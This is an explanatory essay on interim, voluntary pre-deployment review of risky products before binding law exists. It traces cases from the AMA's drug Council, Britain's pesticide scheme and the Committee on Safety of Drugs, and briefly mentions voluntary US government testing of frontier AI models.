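# Interim pre-deployment approval of high-risk products before a binding statute exists

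## What interim approval is and what gives it force

Interim approval is expert review of a hazardous product before anyone sells or uses it, while no law lets an authority forbid the product. Governments, professional bodies and research funders have arranged such reviews for medicines, pesticides, genetic engineering, fertility treatment and, most recently, artificial intelligence. They do so because evidence of a hazard can arrive within weeks, but a statute takes years to draft and pass, and firms go on launching products in the meantime.

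On 4 April 1963, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, Lord Newton spoke for the British government's Ministry of Health in the House of Lords. He said that legislation on medicines was "bound to take time" and that action on their safety "should not wait" for it (Hansard, 1963). Ministers would meanwhile appoint an expert committee to advise on the testing of new drugs, and they relied on drug companies to cooperate.

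American officials were in much the same position in 2026 with frontier AI models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their day. In May CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Those evaluations are voluntary, and the centre had no permanent legal standing, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* pointed out. (It has since acquired its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a change that WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) mentions in passing.)

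The term "approval" overstates the reviewers' power, since a firm can lawfully ignore their opinion. This section explains what kind of approval reviewers can give and why a firm would wait for it.

### Approval and its weaker relatives

Premarket approval is a legal rule that nobody may sell or use a product until an authority approves it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to apply such a rule to frontier AI, adds that the authority bases its decision on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety. For example, a company with a new airliner takes the design to the US Federal Aviation Administration, agrees with it on a set of ground and flight tests, and runs them on prototypes. The company may produce and sell the aircraft only if the results show that the design is safe and the agency has verified them.

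Notification is a much lighter requirement than approval. It is a duty or promise to tell an authority about a product before release, without needing its consent. In the European Union, the manufacturer or importer of a cosmetic must enter the product and its formulation in a European Commission database before the first sale. Poison centres use the formulation to advise on treatment, and inspectors use the other details for monitoring. Nobody checks the entry beforehand, and the Bundesportal, the German government's public-services site, warns companies that notification includes neither approval nor verification of the data. Notification comes closer to review for most products containing nanomaterials, because the company must give six months' notice and the Commission can ask a scientific committee for a risk assessment if it has concerns.

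Clearance is the favourable opinion of a body that has no legal power to refuse. The British drugs committee gave such opinions. Its job, as health minister Kenneth Robinson described it in Hansard (1965), was to "consider and advise manufacturers" on whether they had tested a new drug enough to justify marketing it.

Certification is an outside party's written assurance that a product "conforms to specific requirements", as *Certification*, a glossary entry from the American standards agency NIST, puts it. For example, UL, a testing and certification company, runs a voluntary scheme for the composite materials in wind turbines, and a manufacturer can show the certificate to buyers. A certifier needs written requirements to measure the product against, and there may be none for a new hazard. This is one reason governments in a hurry tend to rely on a committee's judgement. The term can be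 misleading, because the Federal Aviation Administration calls its own process "type certification" although it is premarket approval in every respect.

The last form is self-regulation, in which an industry writes and polices its own rules. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority, for example, could neither fine advertisers nor take them to court because it was a non-statutory body, according to a UK government account of its sanctions. Most advertisers published first and answered complaints afterwards. Review before publication was a sanction imposed only on persistent offenders.

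An interim scheme is a review arrangement without legal power to block a product, used while no statute grants that power. It often takes the form of clearance, but it can also be a promise to notify or an industry's own code.

### Five levers

A firm that submits to voluntary review accepts delay, expense and the risk of an unfavorable result, so it has little reason to agree unless refusing also has drawbacks. A lever is anything other than a legal penalty that creates such drawbacks. Five levers matter, and a scheme may use several at once.

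The threat of legislation is the expectation that a statute will follow if firms do not cooperate. Officials can convey it privately or through public steps such as hearings, white papers and legislative inquiries. *Ruling by bullying*, a study of regulatory threats against internet companies, counts all of these as forms of pressure. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied voluntary environmental agreements in European industry and found that the threat of legislation made firms willing to regulate themselves.

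The UK government's *Designing self- and co-regulation initiatives*, a review of the research literature, accepts that a threat can lead firms to set up a scheme or improve an existing one. It also reports that surveillance and monitoring, without any explicit threat, may do more to improve outcomes. On that reading, a threat can get firms to join a scheme, but someone still has to monitor their conduct afterward.

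The threat also has to be conditional. A firm that expects the same law whatever it does gains little from cooperating, except perhaps a say in the drafting. British drug companies in 1963 were not far from that position, since Lord Newton announced the voluntary scheme and a review of drug law "with a view to legislation" in the same statement. The opposite case is awkward in its own way: if cooperation persuades ministers to drop the bill, the reason for cooperating goes with it. (Economists have turned this choice into a formal model, in which a firm weighs the cost of taking part against the chance and cost of a law.)

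Publicity works through customers, investors and voters who learn that a firm has refused review or failed it. The Advertising Standards Authority relied on it heavily, publishing its rulings every week for the press to pick up. But the UK government review found that reputational incentives work only where enough of the relevant people know about a scheme and think well of it. An interim scheme is usually new, so in its first years hardly anyone outside the industry will have heard of it, and a firm loses little by staying away.

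Control of money or purchasing can be much stronger. The World Health Organization (WHO) states that it "is not a regulatory authority", and it has no power to admit or exclude a medicine in any country. But its prequalification programme assesses the quality, safety and efficacy of health products, and large buyers have tied their spending to the result. The Global Fund (2026), which pays for medicines against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, told manufacturers in March 2026 that its money can in principle buy such products only if they meet any applicable national standards and have either WHO prequalification or the approval of a stringent national regulator. A manufacturer with neither can look for other customers, but it has lost a very large one without a court case or a scandal. This kind of control affects only firms that want the money.

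Professional or trade-association discipline depends on membership. The Advertising Standards Authority could ask the industry's committee to consider withdrawing an advertiser's trading privileges, which hurts a business that needs other businesses to carry its advertisements. A profession can apply similar pressure by reducing demand. A drug that doctors decline to prescribe has few customers, and the British scheme of 1963 needed the cooperation of both the medical profession and the manufacturers. The UK government review expects peer pressure to raise participation in self-regulatory schemes. Such pressure does not work on a company that belongs to no association and does not care what its peers think.

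There is less evidence that liability pushes firms to accept interim approval. Someone injured by a product may sue its maker for negligence, and a maker that refused a review its competitors accepted may find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. *Certified Safe* similarly treats AI firms' negligence liability as an extra cost of taking risks. But liability can also discourage firms from joining a scheme, because they may be held liable for breaking the commitments they make. In November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale advised AI companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check them against what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

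Reviewers also worry about being sued. Lord Cohen's committee, which designed the British scheme, advised that the new drugs committee should not itself warn doctors about a dangerous product, because it might be sued. A Commons debate in Hansard (1963) quotes the passage. The drugs committee was to inform ministers, who would issue the warning.

A buyer can turn away a single manufacturer and a newspaper can name one, but a statute applies to the whole industry, including the firms that behaved well. The threat of legislation is therefore vulnerable to free riders, firms that stay outside a voluntary scheme while benefiting from the trust, or the delay in legislation, that others' cooperation brings. Lord Taylor raised a version of this problem within a week of the 1963 announcement, objecting in a question recorded in Hansard (1963) that the scheme would penalise the progressive companies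 that really tested their drugs and favour "the bad people who do not bother". Lord Hailsham replied for the government that this was an opinion. The objection was sound, because a voluntary scheme does place its burden on the firms that were already inclined to be careful.

### Questions to ask of any scheme

Eight questions cover most of the differences between schemes that use the same lever. Several of these questions came up on 17 May 1963, when the MP Peter Emery asked the Commons to set up a statutory drugs board to replace the government's voluntary committee.

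1. What triggers review? The British plan had two triggers, one before a new drug went into clinical trials and another before its general release. An early trigger gives the reviewers less evidence to go on. A late one finds the firm with its money spent and a launch date in view.

2. Who supplies the evidence? Lord Cohen's committee left laboratory testing with the manufacturers and thought it neither desirable nor practicable to hand the work to a central authority. The reviewers then depend on what the firm chose to test. Somebody also has to pay them. Emery wanted the board to charge fees, since a well-documented application might cost 50 or 100 guineas to examine and an unreliable one more than £1,000. Another MP, Richard Marsh, answered that nobody lets defendants pay the judge's salary.

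3. Who decides? Outside specialists may carry more weight with a sceptical profession than civil servants do. If they only advise, a minister can still sit on their advice.

4. How long does it take? Part of the answer is the default rule, which settles what happens if the reviewer misses its deadline: the product may go ahead, or it must wait. The American drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to turn down an unsafe drug, as *Certified Safe* recounts, and a drug could go on sale once that time ran out. Under an interim scheme the firm may lawfully go ahead on any day it likes, so slow reviewers wear out their own welcome unless the lever is strong. WHO prequalification took an average of 17 months in a study that Health Policy Watch reported, and manufacturers kept applying because they wanted to sell to the big global health agencies.

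5. What happens to a firm that refuses? Sometimes nothing does, and then the scheme has no lever, whatever its founders hoped.

6. What do the reviewers publish? Emery's bill obliged the board to make adverse decisions public, a duty that, he complained, the minister would not accept for his own committee. If reviewers keep refusals private, buyers cannot tell an uncleared product from a cleared one, and publicity drops out as a lever.

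7. Whom does the scheme leave out? Emery thought that 5 or 10 per cent of drug firms fell short of the standards of the rest, and he worried about importers who might sell foreign drugs without checking how anyone had tested them. These were the firms most in need of review and the least likely to ask for it. Products already on sale are another common gap.

8. How does the scheme end?

### Three endings

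A voluntary scheme may end when a legislature gives some authority the power to refuse approval and the voluntary body hands over its work. Lord Cohen's committee wanted this outcome from the start. "No interim measures should be regarded as a justification for delaying this essential task", it wrote of legislation, in a passage that Emery read into Hansard. A new licensing law also has to deal with thousands of products that people already use. It usually does so through licences of right, which products already on the market receive automatically when the law starts. These licences keep pharmacies stocked, but they also cover products that the voluntary reviewers never saw.

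Peers disagreed from the first week of the British scheme about whether an interim scheme brings a statute closer or postpones it. Baroness Summerskill told the Lords that the voluntary plan was "just what the drug industry want". Lord Newton replied that legislating instead, as the dissenters wanted, would mean "still further delay", according to Hansard. Both may have been right, because a working scheme protects people sooner and gives the drafters of a law something to copy, but also makes the law less urgent to a government with other bills to pass.

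The second possible outcome is that the interim scheme becomes permanent without a statute. WHO prequalification dates from the late 1980s and still has no legal power behind it. No world legislature exists to provide that power, but buyers' purchasing power has been an adequate substitute. A national scheme may just as well become permanent because the legislature lost interest as because it satisfied everybody, and we cannot tell which from its survival alone.

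The scheme can also collapse, with firms no longer submitting products and no statute ready to replace it. One prominent refusal that goes unpunished may be enough, because the firms that still comply then bear a delay and an expense that their rival avoids. Outsiders can easily miss the collapse, since the committee may keep meeting long after firms have stopped submitting the important products.

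## Early voluntary schemes for American medicines (1905) and British pesticides (1957)

One of the earliest interim schemes began in 1905, when the American Medical Association (AMA) created a Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry to judge the medicines that manufacturers were promoting to doctors. Congress had failed to extend federal control over food and drugs at the end of the nineteenth century, as Wardell and Lasagna recount in *Regulation and Drug Development*. A joint committee of doctors and pharmacists then proposed a private bureau to certify the purity and strength of medicines at the manufacturers' expense. The committee thought the federal government should do this, but noted that every attempt to get federal control had failed. The AMA's House of Delegates rejected the bureau in 1904 and set up the Council a year later.

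Half a century later, British ministries made a bargain with pesticide manufacturers that worked similarly. Statutes eventually replaced both schemes, for quite different reasons.

### The Council's rules and its lever

The Council first targeted nostrums, remedies whose makers kept the formula secret. Puckner (1919), the Council's secretary, summarized the rules for acceptance in *The Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, Present and Future*. A manufacturer had to declare the product's ingredients and make no untrue or grossly exaggerated claims for it, and the product had to show some promise of therapeutic value. The full rules, in the American Medical Association's *The Propaganda for Reform in Proprietary Medicines*, also dealt with advertising and with false claims about a product's origin.

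Products that passed went into *New and Nonofficial Remedies*, an annual book that first appeared in 1907. The title refers to medicines outside the official pharmacopoeia. Doctors otherwise knew these medicines mainly from manufacturers' advertisements. The Council later added a Seal of Acceptance, and the AMA's journals carried advertisements only for drugs that met the seal's standards on identity, toxicity, efficacy and truthfulness.

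The AMA's leverage came from controlling access to those advertising pages. In *Letter from Chicago*, the journal's editor, Simmons (1905), told other editors that the Council was technically just an advisory committee on the journal's advertisements, but that it would judge products whether or not anyone had offered them for advertisement. This made it harder to escape review by not applying. The AMA also made refusals public. One edition of its *Propaganda for Reform*, which Project Gutenberg reproduces, indexes material on products that the Council had not accepted.

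Refusing advertisements had little effect at first because the AMA controlled only its own pages. Only a few of the some 250 American medical journals in 1905 turned away patent-medicine advertisements, according to a University of Pittsburgh history, so a firm that the Council rejected could advertise almost anywhere else. The AMA therefore asked the other journals to refuse advertisements for any unofficial remedy that the Council had not approved. *Advertising Unofficial Preparations* (1908), a reply from the independent medical press, called the request "gratuitous and unreasonable" and predicted that few journals would follow it. Some state medical societies' journals adopted the Council's judgements as their rule. Michigan's was one, although a critic claimed in *Inconsistency, Thou Art* (1907) that its advertising pages did not follow the rule.

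Another hostile piece, *Look for the Union Label* (1907), noted that the meaning of the list had changed. When the AMA founded the Council, it had said that a product's absence from the list should not count against it. By March 1907 the *California State Journal of Medicine* was telling doctors to view any unlisted product "with suspicion". *Look for the Union Label* called this a boycott, and it had a point, since clearance has little force until buyers treat its absence as a warning. The editors of these hostile pieces also sold advertising space, so they were not neutral, but their anger is decent evidence that the Council's opinion was beginning to cost somebody money. By 1910 *After All, What?!* was complaining that manufacturers felt they had to "stand in" with the AMA to stay in business.

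The Council also judged claims that federal law did not cover. The food and drug law that Congress passed in 1906 did not require medicines to be approved before sale, and in 1911 the Supreme Court held that the law's ban on false statements did not cover claims to cure disease. Congress amended the law the next year to forbid such claims if they were both false and fraudulent. The government then lost a 1922 case over a liniment advertised as a cure for tuberculosis, because a maker who believed in his product had no intent to defraud. The Council could judge a claim exaggerated without proving what the maker believed.

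Wardell and Lasagna judge the Council "strikingly successful". By their account, it drove quacks out of the AMA journal's advertising columns and sometimes out of business, while the leading companies grudgingly improved their products and their claims. In 1946 the AMA's trustees reported that manufacturers were swamping the Council's office with products for review, which suggests that firms could not easily ignore its opinion.

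### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

None of this stopped the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee from selling a medicine in 1937 without testing whether it was toxic. The company's chemist had made a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a new drug against bacterial infections, by dissolving the powder in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent. The company checked only the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell. Elixir Sulfanilamide went on sale that September and killed more than 100 people, many of them children.

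The Council had not accepted the product, and Massengill was not required to submit it. Chemists at the AMA identified the poison only after the first deaths. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no power to act against a medicine just because it was unsafe. It could seize the remaining bottles only because the word "elixir" on the label implied that the liquid contained alcohol, which it did not.

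The failure was in the scheme's coverage rather than the Council's judgement, because the Council never got the chance to judge. Losing the right to advertise in the AMA's journals deterred companies that wanted a good name among doctors, but it did not stop a company from sending out salesmen with a product that nobody had reviewed.

A bill to replace the 1906 law had been before Congress since 1933, and its sponsor, Senator Copeland, had modified it repeatedly over four years as it met what Wardell and Lasagna call "enormous opposition". The deaths ended the stalemate, and Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. Manufacturers now had to apply to the FDA with evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it across state lines. This was premarket approval, although the 60-day default rule favoured the manufacturer.

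The seal remained in use for 17 years after the 1938 Act. The Act dealt with safety but did not require proof that a drug worked, and gave the FDA little control over advertising, so the Council still had something to add. Meanwhile, its independence was getting harder to defend because the AMA relied on income from the firms it judged. Drug advertising paid for a growing share of the AMA's operating expenses after 1924, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Diabetic Bread, Goat Milk Formula, Soda, Sun Lamps, and Cigarettes*.

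The Council dropped the seal in 1955. Senator Kefauver, who led hearings on the drug industry a few years later, charged that the AMA had done so to sell more advertising. Wardell and Lasagna think the reasons probably also included the programme's cost, its enormous workload and a loss of militant spirit within the AMA. Advertising income did rise afterwards, but it had already been rising, so the increase does not establish why the seal was dropped. Congress made proof of efficacy a legal requirement in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. Wardell and Lasagna describe this as the government essentially adopting the seal programme in a more comprehensive form.

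### How the British pesticides scheme worked

Between 1946 and 1950, seven British farm workers died from poisoning by DNOC, a weedkiller they sprayed on cereals. Parliament responded with an Act in 1952 that required employers to provide protective clothing but did not regulate the chemicals themselves. In 1953, a working party under the scientist Solly Zuckerman found that firms could market pesticides without telling any official body, and that officials had no way of learning about new products before they went on sale. It recommended that manufacturers notify the government before selling new products.

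Russell (1992) reports in *Participation in the Development of UK Regulatory Policy for Pesticides* that the ministry and the manufacturers' association then ran a notification scheme on trial for two years before formally adopting it as a two-page gentleman's agreement. According to Hansard, the minister, Derick Heathcoat-Amory, announced it to the Commons in May 1957 and thanked the industry for its cooperation. The scheme was later called the Pesticides Safety Precautions Scheme.

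Two papers from a mid-1970s symposium on water weeds explain the procedure from the industry and government sides. Major wrote *Contribution* for the British Agrochemicals Association, the manufacturers' trade body. J. A. R. Bates of the agriculture ministry wrote the other paper, which was printed alongside it.

A firm had to notify the ministry of any new active ingredient, and of any new use for an old one, such as a move from ornamental plants to food crops. Changes in formulation or dose also required notification if they could create a new risk. The firm could run laboratory work and small trials with its own staff before notifying, but it had to notify before farm workers handled the product or anyone ate the treated crop. Major explained that officials used this early notification to tell the firm what experiments they would want. Getting from discovery to full clearance could take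 seven or eight years and cost about £3 million.

The firm paid for the experiments and supplied all the data. Bates listed a basic set of toxicity studies, including tests of acute poisoning in at least two animal species and tests of repeated doses. Long-term studies were needed when a pesticide would leave residues in food or water, and officials could ask for studies of cancer and birth defects. They also wanted tests on fish, birds and insects.

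Officials could clear minor changes quickly through a panel of advisers. Anything more substantial went to a Scientific Subcommittee of toxicologists, chemists and biologists, which considered only the science. Its parent body, the Advisory Committee, which had an independent chairman and no members from the trade, could also weigh other considerations. Government departments made the final decision.

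Clearance consisted of agreed recommendations for safe use, which the manufacturer printed on the label. They might restrict the crop, the dose and how close to harvest the last spraying could be. Bates gave the example of paraquat, a weedkiller cleared for use in water at 2 milligrams per litre. Someone drinking two litres of freshly treated water a day would take in 4 milligrams, while rat data suggested that a 70-kilogram man could take 10.5 milligrams daily for life without effect. Bates called the margins for such chemicals large. His figures give a margin of less than threefold, though he noted that nobody was likely to drink water at that concentration for long.

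In return, the firm promised not to sell the product until it had agreed on the precautions with officials. The trade associations made notification a condition of membership. Officials often cleared products in stages, allowing limited sales first and full marketing if all went well, and they could revise their recommendations later.

### What the scheme caught and missed

By the mid-1970s, about 300 pesticides were registered, and the government considered about 60 of them toxic enough to need special rules for workers. Bates wrote that the Subcommittee rejected notifications "not infrequently", usually for inadequate data, and that firms could resubmit them with more data. He did not say how many were rejected in total.

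A sister scheme for veterinary products does have figures. According to Hansard (1967), officials considered 42 notifications in 1964, 58 in 1965 and 63 in 1966. Firms accepted the recommendations for safe use in 40, 55 and 58 of these cases, or 94 per cent over the three years. The minister grouped the other ten in a single category covering requests for more information, products that firms withheld or sold only on prescription, and outright rejections. Reviewers were mostly negotiating conditions of sale, so the high acceptance rate does not prove that they approved products without scrutiny. It does suggest that firms rarely found the conditions bad enough to refuse.

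The pesticides scheme was weaker on chemicals already in use. In 1964 the Advisory Committee reported residues of persistent organochlorine insecticides in the foods it examined. It recommended restrictions on two, aldrin and dieldrin, including an end to their use in sheep dips and by amateur gardeners. Manufacturers cooperated in withdrawing some organochlorine uses in stages, so the scheme could be corrected, at least while the trade was willing.

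Farmers were harder to control because they had made no commitment to the government. The scheme determined what went on the label but could not make anyone follow it. Norman Moore of the Nature Conservancy Council wanted to keep the scheme but argued in 1980 that it could not stop farmers from using too much of an approved pesticide or laying poison baits.

In 1964 the manufacturers were asking for a law, partly because sellers outside the associations were undercutting them with uncleared imports. The Advisory Committee recommended compulsory licensing in 1967, and officials drafted a bill in 1968, but it never reached Parliament. By 1971 the Committee thought that uncleared imports had become few and unimportant, and in 1972 the minister, James Prior, abandoned the bill because the voluntary scheme was "now working so effectively". Russell adds that the Conservative government elected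 in 1970 had little enthusiasm for regulation anyway. The threat of legislation had probably helped to improve compliance, which then persuaded ministers to drop the bill.

Complaints about uncleared imports had returned by 1976, and the government asked the industry to police its distributors. This led in 1978 to the British Agrochemical Supply Industry Scheme (BASIS), whose registered distributors promised to handle only cleared products and to supply only other registered distributors. From January 1979 the manufacturers' association barred its members from supplying anyone else. This made the scheme much stronger than the original gentleman's agreement. The association's members accounted for more than 95 per cent of British pesticide sales, so a distributor caught with an uncleared product risked losing access to almost everything it sold.

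### Why ministers changed their minds

On 29 March 1984 the MP Dale Campbell-Savours asked for legislation and called the existing arrangement a "voluntary secret code" between manufacturers and the government. Peggy Fenner, the junior agriculture minister, replied that the scheme had "served the nation well", according to Hansard. Her ministry repeated this on 2 May, but on 10 May the minister, Michael Jopling, announced that the government would legislate at the earliest opportunity.

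Russell gives the best account of the reversal. She was a research assistant in the Commons while the bill was going through, and she interviewed the civil servants and industry representatives involved. Many of these interviews took place two to four years after the decision, and the interviewees had reputations to protect, so exactly how much each cause mattered is uncertain. But her account fits the sequence of events well.

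In 1981 pesticides were cheaper on the continent than in Britain, so brokers and farmers began to import them. Many of these products were identical to ones that officials had already cleared, but the ministry treated them as new because it had promised the original manufacturer to use the safety data only for that manufacturer's notification. An importer had to buy permission to use the data or repeat years of experiments. BASIS made 42 visits to check for uncleared stock, and in December 1982 it suspended five firms for 90 to 180 days.

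The firms complained that this broke European free-trade rules, and the European Commission largely agreed. In February 1983 it formally objected that the British trade agreements distorted competition and warned the manufacturers' association of fines of up to 10 per cent of annual turnover. The association told its members to stop acting against firms that broke the rules. About 50 companies then left BASIS.

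Russell considers this the decisive blow, and the evidence she gives supports that view. The Commission made the industry's only effective sanction unlawful. It did not demand a pesticides law, and the government set up a faster procedure for identical imports without one. But the associations could no longer keep uncleared products off the market, so they lobbied the government to do it. The large multinationals did not mind much, because they already dealt with compulsory registration in countries such as the United States. Companies that sold only in Britain were more reluctant, because a law might make it easier for importers to rely on their data.

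Firms and imports outside the scheme were therefore a cause, but ministers had known about them for 20 years and had twice found a way to cope with them. They became intolerable in 1983 because the private remedy was no longer available.

The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a standing body of official advisers, had less influence on the decision than the exchange in the Commons implies. In 1979 it concluded that the case for full statutory control was not strong enough to justify the risk of disturbing the existing arrangements, and it recommended only reserve powers. The government replied four years later and refused even those. In early 1984 the Royal Commission went further and said that the scheme should have statutory force. Russell found that its reports shaped civil servants' Cabinet paper on pesticides, and that ministers felt vulnerable on the environment and wanted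 to be seen to act. She thinks "more serious pressures" had already pushed the government towards statutory control before the environmental case tipped the balance.

Secrecy is the weakest candidate for a direct cause. Fenner defended it in March 1984, arguing that safety data legally belonged to the companies, and only months earlier the government had told the Royal Commission that confidentiality was essential to the scheme. Secrecy did contribute indirectly, however. The promise of confidentiality prevented officials from using data they already held to clear identical imports, and the European Commission objected to that promise as a possible barrier to trade.

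### What the law added

The Food and Environment Protection Act 1985 gave ministers wide powers over pesticides, which they used to make the Control of Pesticides Regulations 1986. The regulations, available from the World Intellectual Property Organization, forbid anyone to advertise, sell, supply, store or use a pesticide without ministers' approval. An experimental permit allows testing, a provisional approval lets a firm sell for a fixed period while it supplies missing data, and a full approval has no fixed end. These categories follow the stages of the voluntary scheme fairly closely. But the regulations set no deadline for ministers to decide, so a slow review now kept a new product off the market.

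Ministers could also seize an unapproved pesticide, or anything treated with it, and order an illegal import out of the country. The rules applied to farmers and to every seller, whether or not it belonged to a trade association. A minister explained in Hansard (1987) that firms had to show that a new pesticide was effective and, where appropriate, humane. A separate voluntary scheme had previously dealt with effectiveness.

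Secrecy changed less. Anyone could ask to inspect the government's evaluation of a newly approved pesticide, and ministers could release the underlying studies to a person who showed that the evaluation was not enough. Readers could not publish any of this material without written permission.

The government phased in the rules over 15 months. The bans on selling, storing and using unapproved products started on 6 October 1986, and the ban on advertising them followed on 1 January 1987. Antifouling paints for boats came under control in July 1987. According to Hansard (1988), farmers were not legally bound by label conditions, such as the crop and the maximum dose, until 1 January 1988, and the government's agricultural inspectors enforced the rules. People spraying their own or their employer's land needed a certificate of competence, or a certified supervisor, only if they were born after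 31 December 1964, so older farmers could work without a certificate until they retired.

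## Britain's Committee on Safety of Drugs, 1963 to 1971

Six years after the pesticides agreement, Britain's health ministers arranged something similar for medicines, this time in response to the thalidomide disaster. British doctors had prescribed thalidomide, a sedative, from 1958, often to pregnant women with morning sickness, and its sellers advertised it as unusually safe. Taken early in pregnancy, it could leave a child with shortened or missing limbs and damage to the eyes, ears or internal organs. The British distributor withdrew it in December 1961. By the usual estimate, it harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, several hundred of them in Britain.

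No official had examined thalidomide before it went on sale in Britain, because no law required it. Drug companies met few obstacles to launching a product in the 1950s, according to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*, a study of a hormone pregnancy test. Wilson explained in *Living with Drugs*, a mid-1960s magazine column, that laws covered particular groups of substances, such as opiates and antibiotics, but that manufacturers marketed most new drugs entirely on their own responsibility.

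The American experience suggests that a control system of the time could have kept thalidomide off the market, though Wilson thought this most unlikely because nobody was then looking for damage to the foetus. Under the 1938 Act the manufacturer had to satisfy the FDA that thalidomide was safe, and the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better data, partly because of reports that the drug damaged patients' nerves. She had still not approved it when news of the birth defects arrived. A reviewer who insists on decent evidence can stop a drug without foreseeing what is wrong with it. But American officials had little control over clinical trials, and samples that doctors handed out during trials still harmed a few American children.

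In August 1962 British ministers asked Lord Cohen's sub-committee for advice on how to secure proper testing of drugs before release, detect adverse effects early once patients were taking them, and keep doctors informed (Hansard, 1962). The sub-committee recommended a voluntary expert committee, although two of its members dissented because they wanted a law.

### The Committee and its two gates

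Enoch Powell, the Minister of Health, chose Sir Derrick Dunlop, who had been professor of therapeutics at Edinburgh, to chair the new Committee on Safety of Drugs. The first people Powell invited also included three other professors (Hansard, 1963). The Committee first met on 6 June 1963, according to Wellcome Collection's *Clinical Pharmacology in the UK Related Documents*, and began screening drugs at the start of 1964.

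The committee's members were unpaid and part-time, and most were practising doctors. A small full-time staff of doctors and pharmacists, known as assessors, did the daily work. According to The Spectator's *Red taping drugs* (1970), most of the medical assessors had worked in the drug industry at some point. They therefore knew how companies tested drugs and where a dossier was likely to be weak, but companies were also dealing with former colleagues.

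The Committee had three sub-committees, which dealt with toxicity, clinical trials and adverse reactions. A new drug needed clearance twice, once before doctors tried it on patients and again before the company marketed it.

A company with a new compound first gave it to animals to find out what it did to them and how much of it was poisonous. The company then gave it to a few healthy people, usually its own laboratory staff, as Lord Taylor explained to the Lords in March 1964 (Hansard, 1964). Before any patient took the compound, the company sent its results to the Committee. At this first stage, the reviewers had to decide whether the toxicity tests were adequate for a trial to begin, not whether the drug was safe.

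An assessor who found a problem in the dossier phoned the company's medical director to describe it, rather than waiting for the next meeting and sending an official letter. The company might then explain the odd result or send more data. According to Wilson, if the company could not produce enough evidence, it usually withdrew the drug from consideration, so the Committee seldom had to refuse a drug formally.

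If the Committee agreed to a trial, the company later submitted the results from patients and asked to market the drug. A Spectator columnist wrote that this second decision took under three months on average, and claimed that no country with an equally sophisticated system was nearly as fast. He attributed the speed to the lack of procedure. He openly admired the Committee and wanted ministers to leave it alone, and he gave no source for the figure.

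No law set a deadline for reviews, so a company that had promised to wait for clearance had to wait however long the review took. The reviewers' speed helped make that promise tolerable.

The second gate depended on the quality of the trials, which Lord Taylor thought was the weak point of the arrangement. A useful trial needs two similar groups of patients, one taking the drug and the other an identical-looking substitute, with neither patients nor doctors knowing who has which. Otherwise people's expectations affect the results. Taylor said that relatively few British doctors would take on the extra work and even fewer had enough suitable patients, so companies had to search for doctors who could run trials.

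He proposed a Therapeutic Trials Board that would keep a register of competent doctors, allocate drugs to them, pay them with the companies' money and publish the results. He had heard that American doctors received $10,000 to $15,000 per trial, and he did not want companies to pay doctors directly because this could bias the results. Dunlop's Committee could send back a bad trial, but its remit was to judge the evidence that companies brought to it.

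### What held companies to their promise

The scheme rested on a promise by the two trade associations that their members would not start a trial or market a new drug without the Committee's agreement. One association covered prescription medicines and the other covered medicines sold directly to the public. Their promise covered most of the industry at once, though probably not all of the careless firms and importers that had worried Peter Emery.

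The threat of legislation backed the promise. The Spectator thought it was plain to the companies that defiance would force the government to legislate, and Wilson wrote that a law was "the last thing they want". Both columnists took this to be why the companies complied, though neither quoted a company. Ministers were already reviewing drug law, but an industry that complied could still hope for a later or gentler statute, and one scandal would have ended that hope. This is probably enough to explain why large companies cooperated, but it explains little about a small importer, who would have had little influence on the timing of a statute.

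Publicity was the third lever. Dunlop's Committee kept submissions and its decisions confidential, whereas the American Medical Association's Council published its refusals. In February 1965 an MP asked Kenneth Robinson, who had become health minister the previous autumn, to name ten drugs that the Committee had recently rejected. Robinson refused (Hansard, 1965), saying that the Committee had no evidence that anyone had marketed them. He would name a drug only if a company sold it without the Committee's advice or against it. He believed that the possibility of a public statement "would be a very powerful sanction".

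The parliamentary answers contain no case of a company openly selling a drug that the Committee had rejected. According to Hansard, Robinson's predecessor, Anthony Barber, said early in 1964 that he could trace only one lapse, in which two new formulations of the same standard drug had gone on sale without being referred to the Committee. He also said he knew of no unreferred clinical trials.

The nearest thing to defiance came to light in July 1965, when Robinson told the Commons in a written answer (Hansard, 1965) that five drugs from five different manufacturers appeared to have gone on the market without clearance. He attributed all five cases to misunderstanding. The Committee had since cleared three of the drugs, and the other two were no longer on sale. He thought it would be "invidious" to name the drugs or their makers.

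Five months earlier, Robinson had reserved publicity for exactly this kind of case, but he chose not to use it. There was a reasonable argument for restraint, since the companies had come into line and exposing them afterwards might have made the next company slower to admit a mistake. But "misunderstanding" was a generous word for a company's failure to submit a drug to a scheme that the whole industry had agreed to join, and other companies could conclude that a first offence had no consequence beyond a late submission. Robinson did not tell doctors who had prescribed the two abandoned drugs which ones they were.

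The five cases show that a few drugs bypassed the scheme and that these breaches were resolved without a public dispute. Nobody imposed the sanction, so the cases are not evidence that it was powerful. The Committee's files were private, so outsiders had to rely on ministers' statements about how many uncleared drugs there were.

### The submission figures

The Committee received 791 submissions in 1968, 848 in 1969 and 714 in 1970, according to Hansard (1972). Another 554 arrived in the first eight months of 1971, before a statutory committee took over on 1 September. These totals include applications for clinical trials as well as for marketing, so a drug submitted for both could be counted twice.

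Most of the medicines submitted were reformulations or mixtures of established drugs. Michael Alison, a junior health minister, told Parliament that these made up 90.6 per cent of submissions in 1969 and 88.4 per cent in 1970. His answer in Hansard also breaks them down by outcome.

| Reformulations and mixtures | 1969 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 633 | 425 |
| Rejected by the Committee | 31 | 55 |
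| Withdrawn by the applicant | 29 | 21 |
| Could not be proceeded with | 75 | 88 (includes some still awaiting a decision) |
| Sum of the outcomes | 768 | 589 |
| Share of all submissions, by calculation | 768 | 631 |

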